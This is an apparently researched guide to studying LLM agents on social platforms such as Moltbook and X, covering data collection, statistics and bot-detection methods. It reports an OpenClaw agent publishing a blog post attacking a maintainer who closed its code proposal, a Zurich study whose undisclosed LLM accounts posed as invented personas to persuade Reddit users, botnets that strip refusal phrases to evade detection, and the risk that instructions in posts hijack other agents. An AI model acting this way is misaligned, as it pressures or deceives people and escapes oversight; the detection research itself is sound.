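# Studying and Detecting AI Agents That Interact on Public Social Platforms

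## What counts as agents interacting on a public platform

An LLM agent is software that calls a large language model in a loop and turns the model's output into actions. On a social platform, those actions are posts, replies, votes, follows and reposts. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and is responsible for its account. Agents now post on ordinary platforms such as X, Reddit and Bluesky, and on a few sites where only agents are allowed to post. An agent-to-agent interaction occurs when one agent follows another, or replies to, votes on or reposts something the other posted.

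Although such an interaction is easy to define, it is hard to observe, because a reply looks the same on the page whether a timer triggered it, a person dictated it, or a short script took it from a list. Most methods in this field try to infer from public traces what happened on the operator's computer, and they are hard to judge without knowing what goes on there.

### How an agent works through a feed

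Unlike chatbots, agents can carry out tasks on a person's behalf, as Fortune (2026) explained in a report on the agent forum Moltbook. Many agents on Moltbook use OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, can open files there, and sends text to a language model, usually one owned by an outside company, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's models.

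The cycle starts with a timer called the heartbeat, which OpenClaw sets to 30 minutes by default (an hour for some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models). The operator can change the interval, switch the timer off or confine it to certain hours. At each heartbeat, OpenClaw sends the model a standing prompt, which in the spring of 2026 was an instruction to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and answer with a fixed all-clear code if nothing needed attention. OpenClaw discards the all-clear, so a heartbeat with nothing to do leaves no public trace. The default prompt does not mention Moltbook or any other feed, so an agent visits one only if HEARTBEAT.md or its other instructions call for it.

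If the checklist has such a line, the agent requests recent posts through the platform's API, the interface that lets programs use a site without a browser, and the posts join the text that the model works from. That text already includes two files that, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the program loads in every session: SOUL.md, which holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md, which holds its operating instructions. Bau Lab, a research group that has deployed several of these agents, calls this arrangement a scaffold in *OpenClaw AI Agents* because it gives a model a lasting identity without hard-coding one. Given both the persona and the feed, the model chooses whether to reply, start a thread, vote or do nothing. OpenClaw carries out any action with another API call, using the key that ties the agent to its account.

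How much context an agent carries into its next cycle depends on its configuration. By default, a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session and includes the earlier conversation. To save money, an operator can start each heartbeat in a fresh session, which OpenClaw estimates cuts the text per run from about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000. *AGENTS.md*, OpenClaw's template for a new agent's instructions, includes the line "You wake up fresh each session." Only what the agent saves to disk carries over between sessions, and OpenClaw's developers say "there is no hidden state". The agent keeps long-term facts and decisions in MEMORY.md and each day's observations in dated notes.

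This last step matters most for studying whether one agent influenced another. A post can affect an agent's immediate reply just by being in the model's context. It can affect what the agent writes a week later only if it stays in the session or is saved to a file, and neither is guaranteed. As of September 2026, the default heartbeat does no memory upkeep. A separate background process promotes notes into MEMORY.md, but it excludes material from untrusted sources, presumably including strangers' posts.

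Studies of Moltbook from early 2026 commonly describe an agent by its files. *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), lists SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md as the main ones. That list is now partly out of date because OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md and keeps the checklist in a database instead, according to the notes for its 30 August 2026 release, *v2026.8.1*. The heartbeat still runs every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide*. Researchers who ask operators for their configuration files now also have to ask for the database entry.

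Social bots existed long before LLM agents. A social bot is an account that software controls wholly or partly, with or without a language model. The classic kind follows a script, such as reposting anything with a certain hashtag, answering a keyword with a line from a list, or following back every follower. Its author wrote every sentence or template in advance. An LLM agent composes new text each time, can respond to a post's meaning as well as its keywords, and can decide not to post, so repeated wording is a much weaker clue to an agent than to a scripted bot. In some hybrids, a script decides when and where to post and calls a model only for the wording, and it is doubtful whether these count as agents.

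### Where agents meet

Moltbook is the best-known agent-only platform, meaning a site where only agents may post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. It is modelled on Reddit, with topic boards called submolts, comments, and votes up and down, and people may watch. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, an agent joins after its operator shares a sign-up link with it, and the operator also claims the agent with a post on X. Newsday reported that Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* added that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit, and that neither side had disclosed the price. In late 2026 Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership. TechRadar reported about 2.8 million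 registered agents at the time of the sale. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by Garcia, Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin (2026), analysed about 185,000 active ones.

"Agent-only" is a rule that people can break. Before posting, Moltbook users must solve a puzzle meant to let programs through and stop people, the reverse of the usual CAPTCHA. 10a Labs points out that a person can solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, and then post through the API under an agent's name. Another forum for agents, 1F916, does not try to keep people out. Rheingold (2026) quoted a notice from its front page on Mastodon in August: "nothing at the door stops you from posting by hand".

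On a mixed platform, people and agents post in the same feeds. Some agents are declared through a label or a line in the profile, which gives researchers a list of automated accounts to start from. Other declarations are harder to recognise. The software developer Willison (2026) described an incident on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. An account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, and the account responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. Willison recognised an OpenClaw agent from the machine-written text and from the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile, which allude to the software's earlier names. Most visitors would not know enough about OpenClaw to read the emoji as a declaration.

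Undeclared networks are the hardest setting to study. In these networks, an operator uses software to run a group of accounts and presents them as separate people. No list of members exists until someone exposes the network. Two such networks could argue with each other for weeks without either operator knowing that the other side was automated, and a researcher who found one network might mistake the other for its human audience.

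### Four questions that a study may ask

Researchers study four different questions about these accounts: whether an account is automated, whether a language model writes its posts, who decided on each post, and whether one agent changed another.

An invented thread shows how much the answers can differ. A town plans to close its old bridge to cars, and four accounts discuss the plan on a mixed platform. Mara has just told her LLM agent to attack the closure, and it writes and publishes a post claiming that the market will lose 40 stalls, a figure the model made up. BridgeCount, a script, answers every post containing the word "bridge" with yesterday's traffic numbers. When its heartbeat triggers it, Tomas's agent reads the thread and replies that it fears for the market too. It also saves the 40 stalls figure to its notes and repeats it in a different thread the next morning. Ines, who has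 no agent, types an objection, asks a chatbot to polish it and pastes in the result.

| Account | Automated? | Does a language model write the posts? | Who decided on the post? | Did another agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's agent | Yes | Yes | Mara | No |
| BridgeCount | Yes | No | A fixed rule | No; it reacted as it always does |
| Tomas's agent | Yes | Yes | The agent's own loop | Yes; it took over the 40 stalls |
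| Ines | No | In part | Ines | Not an agent |

Only Tomas's agent is posting autonomously, meaning that its own loop triggers the post without a human asking for it. Autonomous posting can still follow a person's wishes closely. Tomas wrote the agent's SOUL.md and may have included a line about standing up for small traders. 10a Labs calls this condition "delegated agency", in which automated systems carry out human-defined instructions while other agents and the platform's ranking affect what they encounter. Such a line would also explain the agent's first reply, which it might have written under any post about the bridge. The figure of 40 stalls is better evidence of influence, because it had no other source. That influence passed from one agent to another, but it began with an order that Mara typed.

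A study can answer one of these questions well but present the result as an answer to another. For example, software that detects machine-written text would probably flag Ines and pass BridgeCount, the opposite of what someone counting automated accounts needs.

The evidence for each of these also comes from a different place. An account's behaviour over weeks may reveal automation, and the text of its posts may reveal that a model wrote them. The operator holds the record of what prompted a post. OpenClaw's session transcripts can retain the heartbeat prompts, so an operator who shared them could show which posts the timer triggered. The public page does not show this, because an operator can also trigger a heartbeat by hand, with text of their choosing, and the resulting post looks no different. Influence is harder still to establish, because it requires estimating what an agent would have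 posted if it had not read the other agent's posts.

### Terms for judging a method

Researchers who classify accounts as agents or non-agents usually report precision, the share of flagged accounts that are agents, and recall, the share of agents that the method flagged. Neither figure means much without ground truth, which consists of accounts whose correct classification the researcher knows independently of the method under test. Researchers can use agents they run themselves as ground truth, but not accounts that an earlier detector picked out, because a new method can score well on those by repeating the old one's mistakes.

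The base rate is the share of examined accounts that are the kind being looked for. When it is low, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. If 200 of 10,000 accounts are agents, a base rate of 2%, a detector that flags 90% of agents and 5% of other accounts will flag 180 agents and 490 others. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 180 out of 670, or 27%. On a site where 8,000 of the 10,000 accounts are agents, the same detector would flag 7,200 agents and 100 others, and its precision would be nearly 99%. Precision measured on Moltbook therefore does not carry over to Reddit.

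A null model is a calculation of what the data would look like if the effect under test were absent. It is easy to choose a bad one when agents run on heartbeats, the timers that wake them at regular intervals. Suppose 100 unrelated agents have 30-minute timers that started at random moments, and each agent posts as soon as it wakes. The chance that any two of them post within a minute of each other is 2 in 30, or 1 in 15. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, so about 330 pairs will post within a minute of each other every half hour without having read each other's posts. Those pairs would look coordinated against a null model that scatters posts at random through the day. A null model that keeps each agent's rhythm and shuffles only the starting times predicts about 330 such pairs, so finding them would not be evidence of contact.

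## Choosing a platform and collecting the data

Researchers can observe agents interacting on Moltbook, X, Bluesky or Reddit, and the choice of platform determines much of what a study can find. All four make replies public, but most don't show the public who voted for what. Since 2024, X has shown who liked a post only to its author, and Moltbook and Reddit publish only vote totals. Bluesky publishes which account liked which post, so it is the only one of the four where an outsider can count how often agents vote for each other.

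| Site | What an outsider can see | Cost of access | What the terms forbid | Are agents marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posts, comments, vote totals, profiles | Free API, about 100 requests a minute in March 2026 | Posting by people | Every account counts as an agent, without proof |
| X | Posts, replies, reposts, like totals | $0.005 per post, $0.010 per profile | Scraping, training models on posts, storing inferred political views | Declared ones carry an "Automated" label |
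| Bluesky | Posts, replies, follows, individual likes, deletions | Free live stream | Unsolicited approaches by bots | Only if the operator adds a label |
| Reddit | Posts, comments, vote totals | Free for approved non-commercial use | Scraping or commercial use without permission | Some are; no complete list exists |

Bluesky is the easiest platform to collect from, because anyone can connect to its live stream of public activity without applying for access. Reddit has become harder to collect from. In 2023 it began charging commercial users $0.24 per 1,000 API calls and kept a free allowance of 100 requests a minute for everyone else. Since late 2025 it has also expected projects to get approval in advance.

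X changed its prices in April 2026. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reported the end of the flat rates of $200 and $5,000. X now charges for each item it returns. Pay-per-use customers can read at most 3 million posts a month, according to X's November price page, and reading that many costs $15,000. Anyone who needs more has to negotiate an Enterprise contract. X charges only once for a post requested several times in a day, but charges again if it is requested the next day. Checking a sample daily for a week to see which posts disappear therefore costs seven times as much as reading it once.

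X's terms may be a bigger obstacle than its prices. X bans the use of its data to train machine-learning models other than its own Grok, which appears to cover a classifier trained on X posts to recognise agents. Researchers must delete a post within 24 hours of its removal from X. They may share at most 1.5 million post IDs with each recipient in 30 days, though academics may get different limits. The recipient then has to buy the posts again, and some will no longer be available. X also treats its rate limits as confidential, which makes them difficult to report in a methods section.

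### Access under the Digital Services Act

European law overrides some of these terms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms, those with about 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give data to researchers who study systemic risks such as harm to elections. X was already on the European Commission's list of these platforms, and the Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly listed platform has four months to comply, so Reddit's duties should start in December. Bluesky and Moltbook are not on the list.

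For public data, covered by Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform. X handled these applications badly, and €40 million of its €120 million fine in December 2025 was for data access failures. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has promised to give eligible researchers free access, screen them faster, and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape public data. It has until mid-January 2027 to do so. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission thought the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has not promised to let scrapers through and could still block them by technical means.

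Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* includes personalised recommendation histories in this category, which could show which posts X recommended to an agent's account. Researchers apply through an EU portal, described in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. A national regulator vets the applicants, and Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision for most platforms. Applicants must hold an academic post, have no commercial interest, complete a data protection assessment and apply separately for each platform, but they need not be in the EU.

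This route opened in October 2025 and has produced no data so far. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that researchers had made almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none had received access. In mid-September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reported, citing a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had still not approved any requests. A study planned for 2027 should not depend on this route.

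Even approved access can leave out nearly half of the posts users see. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed during two election campaigns, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research APIs. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of them. The APIs also left out fields that the platforms send to users' devices, including AI labels, so a researcher could download a labelled post without learning that the platform had marked it as AI-made.

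### A crawl of Moltbook

The largest Moltbook collection covers 61 days, from 27 January to 29 March 2026. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) ran scripts that regularly queried the site's API for new posts, comments, submolts and agents, paging through each list. The API allowed about 100 requests a minute and returned roughly 100 comments per request. To retrieve more of the comments in long threads, Ayan requested them in several sort orders. The public dataset contains 2,194,643 posts, 11,248,895 comments and 175,036 agents.

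Those limits make a crawl slow. Comments have to be requested separately for each post, and making one request for each of the 2.19 million posts takes about 15 days of continuous crawling. On 9 February alone, agents published 371,221 posts, and a single pass over their comments would take two and a half days. The crawler therefore reaches some threads when they are minutes old and others when they are days old, so it should store the time of each visit as well as the time of each post.

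Ayan could check the crawl's coverage because Moltbook publishes its own totals. The crawl collected 92.8% of the posts and 78.8% of the comments. Most of the missing comments belong to very long threads. A group of 3,504 such threads, 0.16% of all posts, holds 52.8% of the comments that Ayan collected.

Two other public datasets cover shorter periods. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts up to the end of January. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, merged ten public datasets into one that runs to 28 February, with 148,335 agents, about 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments. The merged dataset is incomplete, since Ayan counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone, more than MoltNet has for the whole month. MoltNet's comments are a sample, but nobody can say exactly what kind because they come from ten crawlers that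 collected data in different ways.

### Sampling Grok's replies on X

X is too big to crawl in full, so researchers have to sample. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected public exchanges between users and Grok, the AI assistant that replies on X when someone tags it. X's search returns a limited number of results per query, so they divided the period from 7 March to 28 May 2025 into one-minute windows and searched each one separately, which yielded 452,045 posts. For every Grok reply, they used the reply ID to find the post that had prompted it, and from there the post the user was asking about.

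One study of what people ask Grok for used 169,137 complete pairs of prompt and reply. It excluded pairs in which either post was no longer available, threads that Grok had started, and replies by other automated accounts such as AskPerplexity. These exclusions are sensible for that purpose, but they would remove the cases of interest from a study of agent-to-agent interaction. Researchers doing such a study should keep the automated accounts in a separate file.

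Short windows can also bias the sample, because a minute with more matching posts than the search returns will be underrepresented. News events produce such minutes. A sign of this problem is several windows in a row that contain the same maximum number of posts. X sells post counts at $0.005 or $0.010 a request, which a researcher can use to weight the busy minutes correctly. At current prices, the first 452,045 posts would cost about $2,260, not counting the prompts.

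Both collections start from accounts that someone has already declared to be agents, so neither method would find an undeclared network. To find one, a researcher has to sample posts by topic, time or link and then check which accounts are automated.

### How many agents are there?

The share of Moltbook's agents that write ordinary posts depends on which agents are counted. In June 2026, Moltbook's front page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were verified, meaning that a person had claimed them. Ayan's crawl had found 175,036 agents that had posted or commented by the end of March. Of these, 62,779 had written at least one post in ordinary language. The other agents that posted had published only machine-readable commands, mostly to create ("mint") units of a cryptocurrency token.

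| Denominator | Number of agents | Share that wrote ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered, June 2026 | 2,895,874 | 2.2% |
| Registered, at the time of the February leak | about 1,500,000 | 4.2% |
| Verified, June 2026 | 206,839 | 30.4% |
| Seen posting or commenting, to 29 March 2026 | 175,036 | 35.9% |

Only the last row has both numbers from the same source and period. A writer using the other rows could easily describe Moltbook as having almost no conversation, or a fair amount of it, while quoting every number correctly.

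The same care applies to posts, because token commands can make ordinary posts seem to get less response than they do. In Ayan's data, only 28.0% of all posts received a comment, but 62.8% of posts were token commands, of which only 8.2% received one. Among ordinary posts, the share was 61.3%.

A security failure revealed how many people owned the agents on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz's researchers found a key in the website's code that opened the whole database, which listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per owner. Fortune compared the same 17,000 owners with the 1.6 million agents registered a few days later, which gives 94 per owner. Nobody knows how many owners there were by June, so dividing that month's 2.9 million agents by 17,000, which gives 170, may not reflect the actual ratio.

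The average is also a poor measure of how many agents a typical owner had. Moltbook had no limit on registrations, and a simple loop could create millions of accounts. If one person's script had registered 500,000 accounts, the other owners would average 59 agents each. Some agents may have had no owner, since registration and claiming were separate steps.

Statistical tests need to account for who owns the agents. Eighty-eight agents that one person set up from the same persona file are closer to one observation than to 88, and a significance test that treats them as independent will produce too many false positives. MoltNet includes the owner's X account for 35.3% of its agents, so a researcher can group those agents by owner and check whether a result still holds. Grouping the rest by identical profile text is a rough substitute.

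Posting becomes more concentrated as a site loses its novelty. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, found only 3,479 authors on Moltbook between 19 April and 3 May, and the busiest tenth wrote 78.1% of the 202,213 posts. Cha and Kim were testing whether news about law and regulation prompts agents to make claims about agents as a group. When they counted by post, the evidence for an effect looked very strong (p = 0.0001), but a single author had written 46% of the relevant claims, and a more cautious regression gave p = 0.11.

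Published averages can also involve an unstated change of denominator. Feng and colleagues report 137.8 comments per agent, but dividing their total comments by their total agents gives 21.3. They would get the higher figure only by dividing by about 22,900 agents, presumably those that had commented.

### Gaps that bias the results

Truncated threads are the easiest gap to spot, because the number of comments collected stops at or near a multiple of 100 while the post's counter shows more. Truncation barely changes the share of posts with at least one comment, since one collected comment is enough, but it lowers the share of agent pairs that answer each other, because the crawl may catch only one half of an exchange. Collecting comments sorted by newest and by most popular still leaves gaps in the middle of a thread, where an ordinary back-and-forth would be.

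Deletions leave replies without their parent posts. In Bekavac and Palmieri's audit, between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. Platforms also remove spam networks, so a late crawl will tend to miss the most obviously automated accounts, and the sample will look more human as a result. The best protection is to collect posts as they are published and then measure how many disappear. On X, a researcher has to erase the removed posts but can still report how many there were.

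An hour with no posts in the data can mean that the platform was down or that the crawler crashed. If a later crawl finds posts from that hour, the crawler was at fault. Moltbook went offline around the start of February to repair its database and replaced every agent's API key. An agent whose operator was slow to install the new key would have gone quiet for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Researchers who study the gaps between posts should exclude such hours.

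The Moltbook leak let anyone with the exposed key edit any post, and a crawl can't show which posts were edited. Wiz proved that this was possible by changing one. Moltbook fixed the problem at 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Jiang and colleagues' dataset ends 44 minutes earlier, at midnight, so every post in it predates the fix. There is no sign that anyone rewrote posts on a large scale, but a striking post from Moltbook's first week is poor evidence of what an agent wrote.

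Most studies of Moltbook lack a human baseline because the site has no known group of people to compare with its agents. Researchers instead borrow figures from older work on Reddit, where threads typically run two to four replies deep. Ayan found an average depth of 1.03 on Moltbook. Some of that difference may come from agents and some from Moltbook's interface, its token commands or the truncated threads. A mixed platform has people to compare with, but undeclared agents among them make people and agents look more alike than they are, and researchers can't detect this from the data. A researcher can either use posts from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and accept that the topics and the site have changed since, or recruit people whose identity is known.

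### What a researcher may do

Observing public posts is the least intrusive kind of study, but data about agents often include information about people. A profile may link to its owner's X account, and an agent that works with someone's files may post about those files. Researchers should remove owners' names before sharing a dataset, and quote an agent only if the quotation could not embarrass its operator. They should also not use leaked material. The leaked Moltbook database contained 4,060 private conversations, some with working passwords to other services, and Wiz deleted its copy.

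Deploying a declared agent is acceptable if the platform and the community allow it, the profile names who runs it, and people can tell it to stop. X requires approval for AI-written replies and lets a bot reply only to people who contacted it first. That rules out the most useful experiment, which is randomly assigning who gets a reply. Moltbook is more permissive, but its agents run on real people's computers, and those people pay for every model call. A test post that contains instructions might cause a stranger's agent to open a file or send a message, so such tests belong on machines that the researcher owns.

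An undeclared account that only reads, like the test accounts in the election audit, deceives the platform but no other user. One that talks to people deceives them too. An example well known in the field is an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta". Over about four months from November 2024, the team used at least 13 accounts to post 1,783 comments written by language models, without disclosing the use of AI.

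Some comments were based on the post alone. Others were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had predicted from their earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the team's draft, these approaches earned deltas about 17%, 18% and 9% of the time, respectively, compared with roughly 3% for human commenters. Profiling, which intruded most on people's privacy, raised the rate by about one percentage point over using the post alone.

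The models also wrote comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments. Its moderators learned of the study only when the team wrote to them afterwards, and they made it public on 26 April 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, and the university promised stricter reviews. The team decided not to publish.

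The researchers argued that an ethics committee had reviewed the project, that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify it. However, the committee had advised them to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible. According to the moderators, the team also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

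The moderators also disputed that the experiment was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had measured persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting anything. That method is less realistic, because the person reading the reply is no longer defending an opinion in public. But in the live experiment, the team could not know that all the posters were people, and a delta from another undeclared agent would have counted as a changed human mind. A closed copy of a forum avoids both problems. Its users are volunteers whose identity is known, who agree beforehand that some accounts may be automated and learn which ones at the end.

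## Deciding whether a language model runs an account

Researchers studying a mixed platform have no list of which accounts are agents, so they have to work it out from what the accounts have done in public. Some evidence can be found with a search query, while other kinds require an account's history, its followers or a trained classifier. Researchers usually try the easiest kinds first. In the best-documented case, they used an easily found clue to identify fox8, a group of Twitter bots that more sophisticated detectors had failed to identify.

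### Text that gives the account away

Commercial models refuse some requests in stock phrases, and an operator who posts a model's output unchecked will post its refusals too. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) searched Twitter posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for one such phrase, "as an ai language model", and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Of 100 accounts checked by hand, 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or reposting ChatGPT, so the phrase alone had a precision of about 24%.

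While checking, they noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news, cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. The sites looked like news outlets but took all their articles from publications such as Vox and Forbes. They shared an IP address, and pop-ups on them urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites, and this group was named the fox8 botnet. If the sample of 100 was typical, about 2,200 of the accounts were bots, so perhaps a thousand bots belonged to other, unidentified operators.

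Individually, the fox8 bots looked ordinary. They had 74 followers and 150 tweets on average, most of the accounts were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. They were easier to detect as a group, from their connections to one another. Each bot followed about 13 other bots and was followed by about 14, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users are very uneven. The chance that one bot had replied to another was 0.2% per pair, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase. In some of these exchanges, ChatGPT was replying to text that ChatGPT had written, which makes fox8 an early case of agent-to-agent interaction. The case is limited because Yang and Menczer thought that fixed rules chose the bots' actions and ChatGPT only wrote the text.

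Among the bots' recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a language model had written them, and 81% of those were refusals to write something harmful. Harmful requests are the ones that trigger refusals, so the 81% doesn't mean that most of the botnet's output was abusive.

An operator can defeat this method with a keyword filter or a model that doesn't refuse, so the absence of such text is not evidence that a person runs the account. Its presence is strong evidence that a language model runs the account only if the post makes no sense as a quotation or a joke.

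### Profile and history

Before ChatGPT, many researchers used Botometer, a tool from Indiana University that computed more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account and used them to score the account from 0 to 5. With a cut-off of 2.5, it caught almost none of the fox8 bots. Its training data predated ChatGPT, and the bots resembled people in the features it used. Botometer now matters mainly because many older studies relied on it.

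Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, argues that such classifiers can still work if they ignore the text. A language model can reword every post in seconds, but it can't change when the account was created or how many people have followed it. Katyal trained a classifier on 24 account-history features from 2,432 Twitter accounts, including account age, follower ratios and the form of the username. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.977. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only text features reached 0.830, and adding those features to the account history raised the AUC only to 0.981.

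The data may have made the bots too easy to detect. The data date from around 2018, when Twitter gave verified badges to notable accounts. Among the humans, 46% had a badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the classifier may have learned to recognise fame. The humans' accounts were also about six and a half years old on average, younger than most of the fox8 accounts. Account age is an unreliable signal because operators can buy old accounts, as Katyal acknowledges, and a person who joined last week can look like a new bot.

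Even a perfect classifier of this type would show only whether an account is automated. It would flag BridgeCount, the traffic script in the invented bridge thread, as readily as an LLM agent.

### Repetition in what an account does

Scripts tend to repeat themselves, and a compression program can measure how much. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) labels each tweet O for an original post, R for a retweet or P for a reply, and joins the letters chronologically. It then compresses the string with zlib, which replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones. The features are the compressed length and the ratio of compressed to original length. A repetitive account should therefore have a low ratio, but the paper describes such accounts as having high ones, so anyone who reuses the feature should check its direction.

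Wang and colleagues ran an older compression method for comparison. It correctly classified 82% of accounts on data from fox8, but only 53%, barely better than guessing, on BotSim-24, which mixes simulated LLM bots with human accounts.

This test fails when a program chooses its actions at random. On average, 26% of the fox8 bots' tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. If a program picks actions at random in those proportions, each action carries 1.56 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three types. The resulting string compresses about as badly as any string built from three letters can. A person who only retweets produces a string of identical letters, which compresses extremely well.

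The fox8 and BotSim-24 datasets also contain more posts per human than per bot (about 191 versus 131 in fox8, and about 130 versus 68 in BotSim-24). Compressed length grows with the number of posts, so a classifier that uses it could do fairly well from the number of posts alone. Taking the same number of recent posts from every account would prevent this. The time between posts is a separate clue, more useful for telling who triggered a post than whether a model wrote it.

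### Connections to other accounts

Graph-based detectors treat accounts as points in a network and follows or replies as the links between them. A graph neural network describes each account using its own features and those of its neighbours. It repeats this step several times, so each description also reflects accounts several links away. An account with an unremarkable profile can look suspicious because it follows accounts that resemble known bots.

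Accuracy varies widely between detector designs. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a detector called CACL correctly classified 98% of the fox8 data and 97% of BotSim-24. Another, BotDGT, correctly classified 56% of fox8 and 84% of BotSim-24. Three versions of a third design, with different feature sets, ranged from 68% to 97% on fox8 and from 57% to 69% on BotSim-24.

These methods need follower lists or complete reply threads, which are expensive to collect on X. They also depend on bots connecting to one another, and the network around an agent like Tomas's looks like a person's because its contacts are mostly people. Methods that search for coordinated groups don't have to classify each account first, but they can't find an agent that works alone.

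Simulated networks can also produce misleading results. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trained detectors on an older Twitter dataset and tested them on four simulations of LLM bots, which is a harder and fairer test than training and testing on the same data. But one simulation contained only bots, so the researchers added 1,000 human accounts. Because the people behind those accounts never took part in the simulation, they can't have formed the same links as its bots, and a graph detector might separate the two groups for that reason alone.

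### Machine-written text

There are two main ways to detect machine-written text. The first is to run a post through a language model and measure how predictable each token is, because models tend to choose likely words. This method needs no labelled examples. Binoculars, a widely used detector of this type, compares the predictions of two models. The second is to train a classifier on texts labelled as written by a person or by a model.

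Yang and Menczer tried two commercial detectors, OpenAI's AI text classifier and GPTZero, on fox8. OpenAI's tool officially required at least 1,000 characters and GPTZero at least 250, so they first joined all of each bot's tweets into one text. OpenAI's tool scored most of these texts near zero, meaning human. GPTZero gave probabilities near zero for everything, including tweets that identified their author as an AI language model.

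OpenAI's tool did better on single tweets. Its scores, averaged over an account's tweets, were 57.7 for the bots and 48.6 for a comparison group of people, and a threshold of 52.7 separated the two fairly well. The researchers applied that threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts and flagged 815. They examined the 250 with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the tool scored even "Thank you" and "amen" over 60. OpenAI later withdrew the tool.

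Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain mathematically why short posts cause this trouble. A typical detector's score is an average over tokens, and an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are n₀ tokens long. If the mean score of human text is the same at every length, the share it wrongly flags at n tokens is

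1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point that cuts off its top α. A threshold with 1% false positives at 200 tokens will have 5% at 100 tokens, 12% at 50 and 30% at 10.

Binoculars roughly follows this pattern. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens, it wrongly flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens. A simpler detector based on log-likelihood, which measures how predictable a text is under a single model, wrongly flagged only 1%. Its mean score for human text falls as texts get shorter, so the 200-token threshold becomes too strict and the detector misses more machine text.

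A separate threshold for each length fixes the false positives but can't supply the missing evidence. Janga and Zhan set thresholds to flag about 5% of human texts at every length, then counted how much machine text the detectors caught:

| Length in tokens | Caught by log-likelihood | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 59.1% |

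An English tweet of 280 characters is roughly 60 or 70 tokens, so on this evidence Binoculars would miss most machine-written tweets. The machine texts came from two small open models, and text from stronger models may be even harder to detect.

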